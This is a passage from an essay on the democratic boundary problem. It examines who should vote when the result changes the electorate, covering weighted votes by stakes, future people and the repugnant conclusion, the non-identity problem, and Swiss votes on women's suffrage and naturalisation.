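If the town held a preliminary vote on whether the villagers may take part, somebody would first have to decide whether they may take part in that vote, and a vote on that question would need an electorate too. Whelan concluded that democracy, as a method for making group decisions, can't settle who belongs to the group. Even a faultless vote therefore rests on earlier decisions that weren't made democratically.

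Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reply that the regress assumes, for no good reason, that a decision is democratic only if the rules for making it were adopted by a democratic vote. Suppose a monarch gives everyone an equal vote just before abdicating, and the people then freely debate a question and vote on it. Their decision is democratic even though the monarch chose the electorate. Likewise, a king's decree is still a royal decree even if his subjects once voted to have a king.

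Arrhenius (2005), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, and the political philosopher David Miller both separate democracy as a method from the ideals behind it. For example, we might be able to work out from political equality who should have a vote, even if no vote could establish this. So we can still judge some electorates better than others despite Whelan's regress, and anyone with the power to draw up a good electorate can stop the regress.

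A perfectly fair monarch who chose the electorate by decree would still need to know what a good electorate is. A popular answer is the all-affected principle, which includes everyone the decision affects and nobody else. But who is affected can depend on what is decided, and the monarch couldn't solve that problem by decree.

### An electorate that no official could draw up

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, names two main rivals to the all-affected principle. The all-subjected principle gives a say to those who are subject to a decision. The affinity principle, which has fewer supporters, gives a say to people who share a national, social or cultural bond.

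Suppose a region must build a waste incinerator in either its north valley, which has 3,000 adults, or its south valley, which has 5,000. The fumes would harm only the valley that gets the plant, and everyone wants it built in the valley where they don't live. If only people whom the decision actually harms should vote, then the rightful voters are the adults in whichever valley gets the plant. All of them would have voted to build it in the other valley, so neither outcome is self-endorsing.

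As in the reservoir case, knowing everyone's preferences in advance wouldn't help, because whichever group votes, the result makes a different group the rightful voters. The northerners would send the plant south, which would make the southerners the rightful voters. The southerners would send it north, and so would the two valleys voting together, by 5,000 to 3,000. In both cases, the northerners would be the rightful voters.

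As with annexation, the pattern depends on what people prefer. If the south wanted the incinerator for its jobs while the north still opposed it, only a voter roll of southerners would be correct, and an official could draw it up in advance. But a general principle about who may vote has to work in the other cases too.

### Goodin's argument for a nearly universal electorate

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, made this circle the starting point of an argument for letting almost everyone vote. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes and criticises it at length. One can set it out as follows:

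1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a vote on it.
2. On the narrowest reading, a decision affects only the people whose situation it actually changes.
3. Who those people are often depends on which option wins.
4. So nobody can identify them until the vote is over, and the vote can't start without an electorate.
5. The principle must therefore cover everyone whom the decision might affect, which in the example means both valleys.
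6. The options on the ballot are themselves the result of a choice, and other options would have affected other people.
7. So, at least in principle, virtually everyone in the world should have a vote on virtually everything.

The narrow reading has another fault, which supports step 5. Suppose the region must choose between building the plant and doing nothing. If it rejects the plant, nobody's situation changes, so on this reading nobody was entitled to vote. Yet the people who would have breathed the fumes clearly had an interest in the result.

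Step 6 turns a regional vote into a global one. If someone accepted step 5 but stopped there, giving a vote only to the 8,000 people whom one of the listed sites would harm (the union electorate), whoever writes the list would choose the voters. As with any roll that depends on the whole ballot, adding an option that has no chance of winning can then change the result. If officials listed a third, ruinously expensive site on a plateau whose 2,500 adults sided with the north, the plant would be built in the south by 5,500 votes to 5,000. To prevent this, people would need a say in what goes on the list, so Goodin says that everyone should be entitled to vote on "any proposal for proposals".

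Lagerspetz agrees that this is the only coherent reading of the principle but thinks it makes the principle useless. A government could have spent any dollar or hour on something else, so everyone has a possible interest in every decision. People adopted the principle because they hoped it would show where to draw boundaries, but under this reading there would be no boundaries to draw.

Goodin concedes that a worldwide vote on everything is impractical and suggests looking for the best workable approximation. But as Lagerspetz points out, we would need to know what counts as closer to the ideal. If all of humanity can't vote on a local matter, it doesn't follow that the whole country should, because the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one.

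In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin supports a wider franchise with an argument that doesn't depend on unlisted options. Neighbours had good reason to vote together because they dealt with one another often and on many matters, with serious and nearly certain effects. Living nearby used to be a fair guide to who had such dealings, but it has become a poor one because states and firms now deeply affect people far away. This argument rests on facts that researchers could check, and it would extend the vote to particular groups of foreigners but not to everyone.

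### Can it hurt to include people with nothing at stake?

A nearly universal electorate would include many people whom any given decision barely affects. Goodin argued in 2007 that this does no harm, because if a million people have no interest in a question that matters to a thousand, the million will vote at random, their votes will cancel out, and the thousand will decide.

Random votes don't cancel exactly, though. If a million people each toss a coin, the typical gap between the two sides is about 1,000 votes, as large as the whole affected group. Even if all thousand affected people vote the same way, the coin-tossers will overrule them about 16 per cent of the time. If the thousand split 600 to 400, the smaller side will win about 42 per cent of the time.

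A more serious objection, from Lagerspetz, is that people with nothing at stake vote out of prejudice, on trivial or mistaken interests, or because they dislike how other people live, so their votes aren't random. If only 50.1 per cent of the million lean the same way, their lead is 2,000 votes, twice as many as a unanimous thousand could cast. Goodin's reasoning implies that a region that wants autonomy would lose nothing by staying inside a larger state as long as its people kept their votes, which few people in such regions would accept.

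### Narrowing who counts as affected

Someone who wants to keep the principle without a worldwide electorate could reply that being considered for a burden already affects people. House prices fall in both valleys when the region publishes its shortlist, and the valley that is not chosen is better off than if it had been. Both valleys are therefore affected whatever the result, and officials can draw up the roll before the vote. This deals with the circularity in the vote between the two sites, but the same question arises about who should decide the shortlist, because the people of a third valley, which nobody considered, keep their clean air as a result of being left off it.

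Another reply uses expected effects. In Lagerspetz's own formulation of the principle, competent adults have an equal right to take part if and only if a decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. ("Competent adults" sets aside children, animals and future generations.) But if "likely" takes into account each site's chance of winning, the principle becomes circular again. Everyone can predict that the south would outvote the north, so the decision is unlikely to harm the south, and the southerners lose their votes. The northerners then vote alone and send the plant south.

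A better test is how likely each option would be to harm a person if it won. That depends on winds and chimneys, not on who votes. Anyone who faces only a tiny risk from every listed site could then be left off the roll, which keeps the electorate for a given ballot to a reasonable size. Somebody must still decide how large a risk entitles a person to vote, and whoever writes the ballot still affects who is on the roll by choosing which sites to list.

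### Weighting votes by what people have at stake

Instead of looking for a line between affected and unaffected people, a group could let votes vary in weight. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's share of the votes on a decision should equal their share of the total stakes. If sᵢ measures how strongly the decision affects person i's interests, then

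weight of i's vote = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

One argument for weighting votes by stakes adapts the familiar idea that people should control their own lives. Nobody can have sole control of a collective decision, but people can share control, and they have a stronger claim to it where more of their own life is at stake. Suppose three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different one of them, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who don't. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by 2–1, and nobody gets the thing they care about most. If votes are weighted by stakes of 10, 1 and 1, the person who cares most about each proposal has ten twelfths of the vote on it, and all three pass.

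Angell and Huseby take up Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's reply to the slogan "one person, one vote". The reply is that equal respect supports equal votes only when people have about the same amount to lose, because otherwise those who hardly care can outvote those with a great deal to lose.

In the incinerator case, suppose the north valley traps fumes, so each resident there would lose 10 units of well-being if the plant were built nearby, while each resident of the windier south would lose 4. With equal votes, the south wins and the plant goes north, where residents lose 30,000 units in total. If votes are weighted by how much each resident stands to lose, the north outvotes the south by 30,000 to 20,000 and the plant goes south. If people vote for whatever harms them least, weighted voting puts the plant where it does less total harm.

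Weighting also makes a wide electorate less alarming, because people far away would each have almost no weight, though their combined weight could still be large. A billion people with a stake of 0.0001 each would have 100,000 units in total, twice as much as the two valleys combined.

To avoid the circle, each person's stake has to be the difference between the options for that person. If stakes measured only what actually happened to people, the valley that received the plant would have all the weight, and the weights would again depend on the result. Angell and Huseby leave open whether actual, probable or possible effects should count. Each person has a single stake when there are only two sites to compare. If there are three, a northerner has a lot at stake between the north and the plateau but little between the plateau and the south, so the weights must either change from one comparison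 to the next or depend on the whole list of sites.

Proposals differ on how to assign weights. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among all the decisions that affect them. They count a vote in a powerful country as more power, so a French voter and a Swedish voter who both fell in love with Australians would get different weights in Australia, even if its visa rules mattered equally to both. Angell and Huseby think this gives up people's control over their own lives in order to divide power equally for its own sake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give more weight to people who have less than justice entitles them to. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that this scheme would build one view of it into the voting rules in advance.

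Their own scheme is open to a similar objection. Lagerspetz points out that any system of weights presupposes agreement about what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how strongly, and how to balance them fairly, which are the things people argue about in politics. If an engineer persuades the officials that each northerner would lose 5 units instead of 10, the north's total falls to 15,000 and the plant goes north after all, so the engineer has in effect decided the result before anyone votes.

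Past systems of unequal votes give another reason for caution. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, a voter could have from 1 to 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. In Prussia, the two higher tax classes contained 13 to 20 per cent of adult men and could dominate politics. Defenders justified these systems partly by arguing that people with more property had more at stake. Angell and Huseby reply that money doesn't measure how much something matters to a person's life, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it. A poor community's claim to a site on which its way of life depends may outweigh a billionaire's investment. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

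### A say without a vote

People affected by a decision may have a claim to something less than a vote. In a paper collected in Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), David Miller gives the example of a job interview. The decision matters more to the candidates than to the interviewers, but nobody thinks the candidates should be on the panel. They can demand only that the panel consider them fairly. Miller thinks this is usually all that people can demand when their interests are at stake, though they sometimes have a right to take part in the decision.

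Lagerspetz likewise defends a right to be heard, which might include being informed and consulted, lodging a complaint, appealing a decision or going to court. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe the principle's appeal in similarly broad terms, as the thought that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them.

A right to be heard works much better than a right to vote when it is unclear who is affected. If the region invites both valleys and the plateau to a hearing, and it turns out that the plateau was never at risk, the officials have wasted an afternoon. Giving the plateau 2,500 votes by the same mistake could have changed the result. The drawback is that the northerners may speak at every hearing and still lose the vote by 5,000 to 3,000.

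Limits on what the majority may do would protect the people affected more than a vote would. Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, argues that democratic theorists should pay more attention to those limits and less to who makes the decision. For instance, a region might forbid any plant whose emissions exceed a safe level, whoever votes for it. *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, a chapter in Fung and Gray's *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), makes a similar case about temporary foreign workers. Many would probably give up basic rights for a visa, but desperate people will agree to almost anything, so giving them a say doesn't make the bargain acceptable. Such limits settle only part of the question, because if two possible sites for a plant are both safe but unpleasant, somebody still has to choose between them.

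### Does being subject to the law avoid the circle?

Under the all-subjected principle, the people bound by a decision should have a vote on it. This idea did more than the all-affected principle to extend the right to vote. The French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges appealed to it when she argued that women who could go to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature.

Defenders of giving the vote to everyone subject to the laws claim that this avoids the circle in which the result decides who should have voted. Lagerspetz reports Ludvig Beckman's argument that everyone in a jurisdiction is equally subject to its authority, so we know before the vote who the voters should be. This works when a region is deciding which of two valleys gets an incinerator, since both valleys are under the region's laws wherever the plant goes. Lagerspetz objects that many laws make no practical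 difference to most of the people they bind. That is a reason to doubt that everyone is equally affected, but it doesn't make the list of eligible voters depend on the result.

A vote on annexation can change who is subject to a town's laws. If the town annexes a village, the villagers become subject to them. A vote on a law can also decide whom that law binds. Most states claim a right to prosecute at least some acts by foreigners abroad, such as counterfeiting the state's currency. If a parliament passes such a law, it binds people all over the world who would not otherwise be bound by it. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin infers that the all-subjected principle, too, would give many foreigners a vote, at least on those laws.

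David Miller answers that few people outside the United States know or care that American law would apply to them if they committed certain crimes abroad. He thinks subjection to a law justifies a vote only if it shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with even the most credible account of what it is to be subject to a law. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one. This fits Miller's account of subjection, because a law that shapes someone's life affects them. But it would bring back the circle that the all-subjected principle was supposed to avoid.

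Two papers in Bowman's collection defend the all-subjected principle. Beckman argues that "law" in the principle should mean an institutionalised system of norms. If people are subject to the system as a whole rather than to each statute separately, a new law about counterfeiting needn't change the electoral roll. Annexation still would, because it brings new people under the system.

Vuko Andrić derives the principle from the idea that democracy is self-government. A group governs itself only if the people who make its decisions are also the people over whom they are made. Members of a democratic group have equal rights to take part, so a person should have a vote if and only if they belong to the group over which the decision is made. If making a decision "over" people means affecting their interests, this argument yields the all-affected principle. Andrić thinks it is more natural to say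 that we govern people when we bind or coerce them, which yields the all-subjected principle.

Pollution that crosses a border looks like a counterexample, because the neighbours who breathe it aren't bound by the law that permits it. Andrić replies that their lack of a vote can't be what makes the pollution wrong. If there were only a few of them, we could give them all votes, they would be outvoted, and poisoning them would still be wrong. This shows that including people doesn't make it acceptable to harm them, but a decision can be wrong for two reasons at once, so leaving them out may also have been wrong.

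Under Andrić's formula, both the town and the village should vote on a decision to annex, because it binds both, but only the town should vote on a decision to stay apart, because it binds only the town. This is awkward in the reservoir case, where neither decision could win a majority of the people entitled to make it.

### Choosing an electorate for many decisions

In his paper in Bowman's collection, David Miller explains why the all-subjected principle fails here. He divides the boundary problem into three questions: who may take part in a decision, where and to whom it applies, and which issues the group may decide. The principle covers only the first question and applies only once the other two are settled, but annexation changes where and to whom the town's decisions apply.

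Miller prefers to ask which groups are likely to work well as democracies, and he judges them by political equality and solidarity. Equality requires members to have a roughly equal chance of influencing results. A single vote can't provide this, because one side wins and the other loses. Over many votes, members can each expect to be on the winning side more often than not, provided the majorities keep changing. Miller therefore favours a stable membership that decides many issues over a new roll for each one. Solidarity makes people readier to accept votes they lose and less willing to impose results that others would find intolerable.

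On this view, the region should let both valleys vote on the incinerator, as they do on roads, schools and hospitals, rather than try to work out who it affects. The northerners may lose this vote and win others. If every issue divides north from south, however, the south's 5,000 will always win. Miller would count that as a reason to redraw the boundary or move some decisions to another level of government.

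This avoids the circle in everyday decisions, because the voter roll no longer depends on the question. It helps less when the vote is about the boundary itself. Miller notes that theorists disagree about where solidarity comes from. Some think a group needs a shared identity before it governs itself, while others think almost any group can develop solidarity by governing itself for long enough. If the second view is right, the town and the village might make one good democracy after twenty years together or two after twenty years apart, because whichever boundary they chose would help create the solidarity that justified it.

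## Voters who will exist only if one option wins

When the island community votes on support for couples who want children, some of the people with the most at stake will exist only if the measure passes. The community can't consult them beforehand the way the town could consult the villagers. Setälä (2024) adds in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* that future people can't authorise anyone to speak for them, remove a bad representative or contradict what people claim in their name.

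Suppose the island has ten inhabitants, who must choose between two plans. Welfare here means how good a person's whole life is for them, and a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented.)

| Plan | Ten existing islanders | Ninety additional people | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 each | Never exist | 100 |
| y | 4 each | 1 each | 130 |

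The islanders choose x by 10–0. Since x leaves them as the whole electorate, x is self-endorsing. If the 90 would all be glad to be alive, y is self-endorsing too, because the enlarged electorate would back it by 90–10 once they had grown up. If it makes no sense to compare their lives with never having lived, the 90 would have no preference between the plans. Even an electorate of 100 would then prefer x by 10–0, so y would not be self-endorsing.

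### Guardian angels

In a paper in Bowman's collection, Arrhenius imagines that every possible future person has a perfect representative, a guardian angel who votes for whichever option is best for that person and ignores everybody else. Living people who can't cast a vote, such as infants, may have one too. Arrhenius uses the angels to work out what fair representation would lead to, and doesn't propose them as an institution.

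Only some versions of the all-affected principle require something impossible. One version says that affected people must take part in person, which people who don't exist yet can't do. Another version defines an ideal, under which a decision is fully democratic if and only if each person's influence is in proportion to how much the decision affects their interests. This definition doesn't oblige anyone to include future people. If they can't have any influence, the definition implies only that no decision affecting them is fully democratic.

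To get an obligation, Arrhenius adds that decisions ought to be as democratic as possible, other things being equal, and that a representative can stand in for someone who can't take part. On the resulting version, everyone with interests at stake ought to have a representative whose influence is proportional to those stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend a similar principle. Arrhenius's version is the one that leads, with some further assumptions, to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare.

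### How weighted votes add up to total welfare

Each person, or their angel, votes for the option that gives that person more welfare, with a weight equal to the difference. This requires a welfare scale that has a true zero and allows comparisons between people. If someone would exist under only one option, their stake is their welfare under that option, so non-existence in effect scores zero. The option with the greater total weight of votes wins.

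Someone who is better off under x adds wᵢ(x) − wᵢ(y) to x's lead. Someone who is better off under y reduces x's lead by wᵢ(y) − wᵢ(x), which is the same as adding wᵢ(x) − wᵢ(y). Everyone therefore contributes the same expression, whichever way they vote, and

x's lead = Σᵢ [wᵢ(x) − wᵢ(y)] = total welfare under x − total welfare under y.

On the island, each of the ten inhabitants would lose 6 units under y, so together they cast 60 votes for x. The 90 angels cast one vote each for y. Plan y wins by 90 to 60, and its lead of 30 equals the difference between the two plans' welfare totals, 130 and 100. If a plan would create five people so miserable that each had a welfare of −20, their angels would cast 100 votes against it.

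Which option wins depends on how votes are weighted. Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, compares a future with ten billion very happy people and one with eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If every possible person's representative has one vote, the eleven billion win. If votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, the ten billion win. Tännsjö concludes that democratic institutions with such weights would work in accordance with total utilitarianism. Brighouse and Fleurbaey had a similar result for a fixed population, and Arrhenius extends it to people whose existence depends on the choice. He notes that the option with the larger total welfare still wins if some people vote for whatever maximises everyone's welfare rather than their own, because this can only add to its lead.

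Weighting votes by stakes also removes two faults that appeared when the electorate changed with the options. A ranking by total welfare can't contain a cycle, and a third option with no chance of winning can't change the result between x and y, because people who would exist only under the third option have no stake in that comparison. For the same reason, extending Goodin's nearly universal electorate to everyone who might ever be born would do no harm under this weighting.

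But somebody has to supply the numbers, and no ballot can reveal the welfare of people who don't exist. If the island's officials expect 50 additional people instead of 90, x wins by 60 to 50. Real representatives of the future would depend on such forecasts, and they would have interests of their own. Setälä distinguishes two faults, both of which guardian angels lack by definition. Misrepresentation is when people misjudge what future generations need or distort it to suit themselves. Negligence is when they may know those needs well enough but don't give them proper weight.

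### Outvoted by lives barely worth living

Suppose y would cut the ten islanders' welfare from 10 to 0.1 each and add 991 people who also have 0.1. The islanders would lose 99 units in total, which gives them 99 votes against y. The angels have 99.1 votes, so y wins. Everyone on the island would then have a life barely worth living, when ten people could have had excellent lives.

The philosopher Derek Parfit named this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) states that, compared with the existence of many people who all have a very high quality of life, the existence of some much larger number of people would be better, even though their lives would be barely worth living. Total utilitarianism implies this, and so does any vote that always agrees with it.

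Arrhenius acknowledges that future people represented in this way will sometimes crowd out the influence of the living, which may seem the opposite of democracy. He says one could take this as a refutation of the voting scheme or as a new reason, drawn partly from democratic ideas, to accept the repugnant conclusion. That reason is weak, because the scheme reaches the conclusion only by counting a small amount of welfare for someone who would otherwise not exist as a gain that can offset a loss to someone who exists anyway. People who reject the repugnant conclusion can reject that assumption too and still hold that larger stakes deserve more influence.

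Changing the weights might help. Parfit tries to defend a form of lexical superiority, on which enough of some higher good outweighs any amount of a lesser one. In a vote, this might mean that no number of small stakes could outweigh a large enough one. Tännsjö objects that such adjustments come from particular moral views and have no basis in the idea of democracy as a way of adding up interests. But leaving the weights alone also relies on a disputed moral view, because the voting rule then ranks options by total welfare.

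It is also hard to find a moral theory that does better. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) report in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that theories which avoid the repugnant conclusion tend to have other very counterintuitive implications, and that the problem arises for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least somewhat when other things are equal. So the conclusion alone doesn't show that the voting scheme is at fault.

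### If non-existence has no score

Many philosophers deny that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. On this view, x is neither better nor worse for the 90 additional people, who would never exist if it won. Their angels are therefore indifferent, and x wins 60 to 0. A vote of existing people alone would have the same result.

If non-existence does have a score, c, then each of the 90 gains 1 − c from y, so y wins only if 90(1 − c) is more than 60, which requires c to be below one third.

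| How the additional people count | Votes for x | Votes for y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only existing people vote | 60 | 0 | x |
| Existence can't be compared with non-existence | 60 | 0 | x |
| Non-existence scores 0 | 60 | 90 | y |
| Non-existence scores 0.5 | 60 | 45 | x |
| Non-existence scores 2 | 150 | 0 | x |

In the last row, the angels vote to keep their charges from being born, even though those lives would be worth living.

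The first two rows agree only because nobody on this island will be born under both plans. Suppose we add to the 90 another 20 children who will be born whichever plan wins, with welfare of 3 under x and 7 under y. Since they exist under both plans, their angels can compare the two and cast 80 votes for y. Plan y now wins 80 to 60 if existence can't be compared with non-existence, but x still wins 60 to 0 if only people already alive count.

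Arrhenius shows that when non-existence has no score, the weighted vote ranks options by the total welfare of the people who exist under both. He calls this view necessitarian total utilitarianism. It avoids the repugnant result on the island because only the islanders' losses count. If two possible future populations have nobody in common and the choice doesn't affect the living, the vote is a tie, even if one population would be far happier. Because most future people would exist under only one of two options, Arrhenius expects that "the present people will rule the world".

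This view can also produce a cycle because it counts only the voters whom both options share. This happened among the garden charters and in Temkin's example. Scoring non-existence at zero removes the cycle. In Sakamoto's numbers for Temkin's example, each outcome has two people, with welfare of 2 and 1, so every total is 3 and all three outcomes tie.

The more serious problem is that this view could allow voters to create miserable people. Suppose a plan would give each of the ten islanders one extra unit of welfare by creating 1,000 people who suffer so badly that they would rather never have lived. If non-existence can't be compared with existence, those 1,000 people have nothing at stake in their own creation, and the plan passes by 10 to 0. Few people would accept that result. Someone could count bad lives as losses without counting good lives as gains, but would have to explain why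 non-existence can be better than a terrible life yet not worse than a good one.

### People who owe their lives to a bad policy

Policies with no obvious connection to births also change who will be born. A person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so a small change in when their parents conceive would usually produce somebody else. Energy, transport and tax policies alter where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit thought it plausible that, three centuries after a choice between two such policies, nobody living in the community would have been born if the other policy had been chosen.

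In Parfit's best-known example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a community must decide whether to conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for about two centuries and then much worse for many more. Most people think this is a strong reason against depletion. Yet the people who endure the bad centuries would never have existed if the community had chosen conservation. If their lives are still worth living, depletion isn't worse for them than conservation.

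This is the non-identity problem, in which three common beliefs can't all be true. The first is that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. The second is that giving someone a flawed but worthwhile life doesn't make things worse for them if they could never have had a better one. The third is that some acts of this kind, such as depletion, are still wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers have accepted that at least one of these beliefs is false, and they most often reject the first.

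The problem matters for a voter roll because the people who live with a policy may have no reason of their own to wish it undone. In Tännsjö's example, we could create either ten billion happy people or eleven billion people whose lives are barely worth living. Whichever population we create, its representatives report that they are content with the choice. Either choice therefore passes the self-endorsement test, just as both annexation and rejection can.

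Weighting votes by the welfare at stake can favor conservation over depletion, but only if possible people count. Suppose depletion would give each of 1,000 living people one extra unit of welfare. In 400 years, 1,000 people will be alive under either policy, but they will be different people. Those alive after conservation would have welfare of 8 each, and those alive after depletion would have 3 each. Assume nobody else's welfare is at stake. If non-existence scores zero, conservation wins by 8,000 votes to 4,000, with depletion getting 1,000 votes from the living and 3,000 from the people it would create. If non-existence has no score, only the living have votes, and depletion wins by 1,000 to 0.

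So counting possible people gives the answer most of us want about depletion but, if there are enough newcomers, not the one most of us want about the island. Ignoring possible people reverses both results.

### Do our decisions affect distant people at all?

Tännsjö uses the non-identity problem to defend the all-affected principle, which says that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. He is responding to the objection that our political decisions affect future people, who can't take part in them, so the principle is wrong or at least utopian. Others have proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of posterity, as the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren did in 1983. Tännsjö rejects this because future people could never hold such representatives to account. He instead denies that ordinary political decisions affect people who will live several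 generations from now.

Tännsjö's argument covers three kinds of people who might live in the distant future. The first will exist whichever way a major decision goes. Hardly anyone is in this group, and those who are, perhaps in some isolated place, probably won't feel the decision's effects, because a decision that mattered much to their lives would probably also have changed who was born there. The second will exist because of the decision. A different decision wouldn't have given them better lives, since other people would have lived instead. The third could have existed but never will, and Tännsjö finds it hard to see how we could affect someone who never exists. He says the same about people whose lives would be miserable, because preventing their birth wouldn't improve their situation.

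One objection, which Tännsjö says he has heard several times at conferences, is that nuclear waste threatens future people whoever they turn out to be. They will all need clean water and soil, so their common interests should count. Tännsjö replies that if careless disposal also determined who was born, everyone who lives with the waste and has a life worth living should be glad of the decision. He doesn't see how they could share an interest that none of them has individually. He still thinks careless disposal is wrong, but not because it wrongs anyone in particular.

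The reply depends on what it means to affect someone. Tännsjö means making a person better or worse off than they would otherwise have been, which suits his view of democracy as a way of adding up gains and losses. Angell and Huseby, however, want affected people to have a say because people should have some control over their own lives. If a woman living 400 years from now can't drink from her well because of where we put our waste, our decision has shaped her life. On that reasoning, she has a claim to influence the decision even if she wouldn't have existed without it. Tännsjö's defence therefore works if the all-affected principle is justified as a way of adding up gains and losses, but not if it is justified as a way of giving people some control over their lives.

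Some distant effects may also meet Tännsjö's own definition. He agrees with the philosopher Alan Carter that one person can harm another many generations later, for example by hiding a can of poisoned food that somebody eventually finds and eats. Tännsjö thinks such cases have little relevance to politics, but a government might choose between two seals for an underground waste store that cost the same and take equally long to fit. The choice might make almost no difference above ground until the weaker seal failed centuries later, and its victims could be people who would have existed either way. Choices with so little effect in the meantime must be rare. Ernest Partridge, discussing Carter's dispute with Thomas Schwartz, suggests that both may have underestimated how easily a different choice leads to different people being born.

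The argument is weakest for people who will be born soon. A baby conceived before a vote on school funding will probably exist whatever the result, and the decision can make its life better or worse. Tännsjö relies on our ordinary concern for our children and grandchildren to protect the next few generations. But that concern doesn't give them a say, just as a villager with a kind cousin in the town still has no say in the annexation. So the objection Tännsjö set out to answer, that decisions affect people who can't take part in them, still holds for these future people.

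For the more distant future, Tännsjö would give up on adding up interests and instead ask living voters to look for the morally right answer. He appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem. If a question has a correct answer, and voters judge it independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time.

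If each voter is right only 49 per cent of the time, however, the majority is right only about 26 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Tännsjö's proposal therefore works only if voters will choose the right answer even when it goes against their own interests. Setälä thinks neglect of future people is especially likely when their welfare requires sacrifices from the living, as it can in pensions and climate policy. She expects open deliberation to correct mistaken claims about what future people need, but is less confident that it can persuade voters to accept those sacrifices.

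## How real groups and AI agents have voted on their own membership

Tännsjö would rely on voters to put the right answer ahead of their own interests. Votes on admitting new members give some evidence of how often voters do this, since each new member makes every existing member's vote count for slightly less.

### Swiss men and the vote for women

Until 1971 only men could vote in Swiss federal referendums, so women couldn't get the federal vote until a majority of men agreed. Campaigners had been asking for decades. In 1929, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Women suffrage*, 170,397 women and 78,840 men signed a petition, which came to nothing. Men then voted on the question twice, with the results recorded in *1959 Swiss referendums* and Wikipedia's *1971 Swiss women's suffrage referendum*:

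| Date | For | Against | Share in favour | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 1959 | 323,727 | 654,939 | 33.1% | 66.7% |
| 7 February 1971 | 621,109 | 323,882 | 65.7% | 57.7% |

The rule about who could vote was the same both times. Between the votes, some men changed their minds, some older opponents died, and younger men came of age. The fall in turnout suggests that other opponents may have stayed home. The totals can't show how much each of these contributed.

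The Swiss referendum results allow a rough test of self-endorsement. If as many women as men had voted in 1959, women's suffrage would have won a majority of the enlarged electorate with the support of just over 66.9 per cent of the women. The men alone clearly preferred to keep women out, so both outcomes would then have been self-endorsing, as when a town turns away villagers who want to join. In 1971, again assuming equal turnout, the enlarged electorate would have rejected women's suffrage only if more than 65.7 per cent of women had opposed it.

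The Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland* credits the change to women's persistence, a more liberal society and pressure from abroad. By 1959 women could already vote in almost all of Europe. A photograph published by Swissinfo shows women demonstrating outside parliament in 1969, as its members began to debate the European Convention on Human Rights. These influences affected the whole country at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

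Comparisons between places offer firmer evidence. *How Vatican II influenced female enfranchisement* (2017) uses voting data from 1919 to 1984 to compare Catholic and Protestant municipalities before and after the Second Vatican Council, the Catholic Church's reform council of 1962–65. Support for women's suffrage rose in the Catholic municipalities relative to the Protestant ones. This suggests that religion explains part of the change, provided support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

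Brey, Cefala and García-Peñalosa find in *Technology Adoption and Women's Rights* that places that adopted electricity by the 1910s gave women's suffrage more support in 1959. They argue that electricity brought economic development, which led to more equal views of men and women. They use each area's natural potential for water power to separate this effect from other local differences. Their finding helps explain why some places supported suffrage more than others in 1959, but it explains less about why the national result reversed.

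Some men could also see what happened when women voted nearby. Vaud gave women the vote in cantonal matters in 1959, and Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021) lists eight more cantons that followed by the end of 1970. Their example may have reassured men elsewhere. But Slotwinski and Stutzer (2019) see the struggle for suffrage as partly reflecting social changes that were altering women's lives whether or not they could vote. Those changes may have led both the cantons and the country to give women the vote.

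Koukal and Eichenberger (2017), in *Explaining a Paradox of Democracy*, study when strong local direct democracy became a barrier to women's suffrage. One possible reason is that a man who votes directly on taxes and schools gives up more by sharing his vote than one who only elects representatives. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, for example, the electorate resisted until Switzerland's highest court forced the canton to let women vote in cantonal elections, which they could do from 1991.

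*Does Female Suffrage Increase Public Support for Government Spending?* reports that the men-only electorate rejected a proposal on federal finances in November 1970, and that men and women together accepted another seven months later. The paper attributes the different results directly to the change in the electorate. That is plausible, but some men may have changed their minds in those seven months, and the second proposal came after voters had rejected the first.

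### Voting on one applicant at a time

The suffrage referendums admitted half the adult population at once. Swiss voters have also decided on newcomers one by one, because a foreigner can't become Swiss without first becoming a citizen of a municipality. Until 2003, some municipalities put each application to a secret ballot. Voters received a leaflet with details such as the applicant's origin, job, education and language skills, and a simple majority decided. Successful applicants could vote immediately.

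*Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) uses the leaflets and results from 2,429 votes on citizenship applications in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. The leaflets contained the same descriptions of applicants that voters saw, so the researchers could compare applicants in the same municipality who looked alike on paper but came from different countries.

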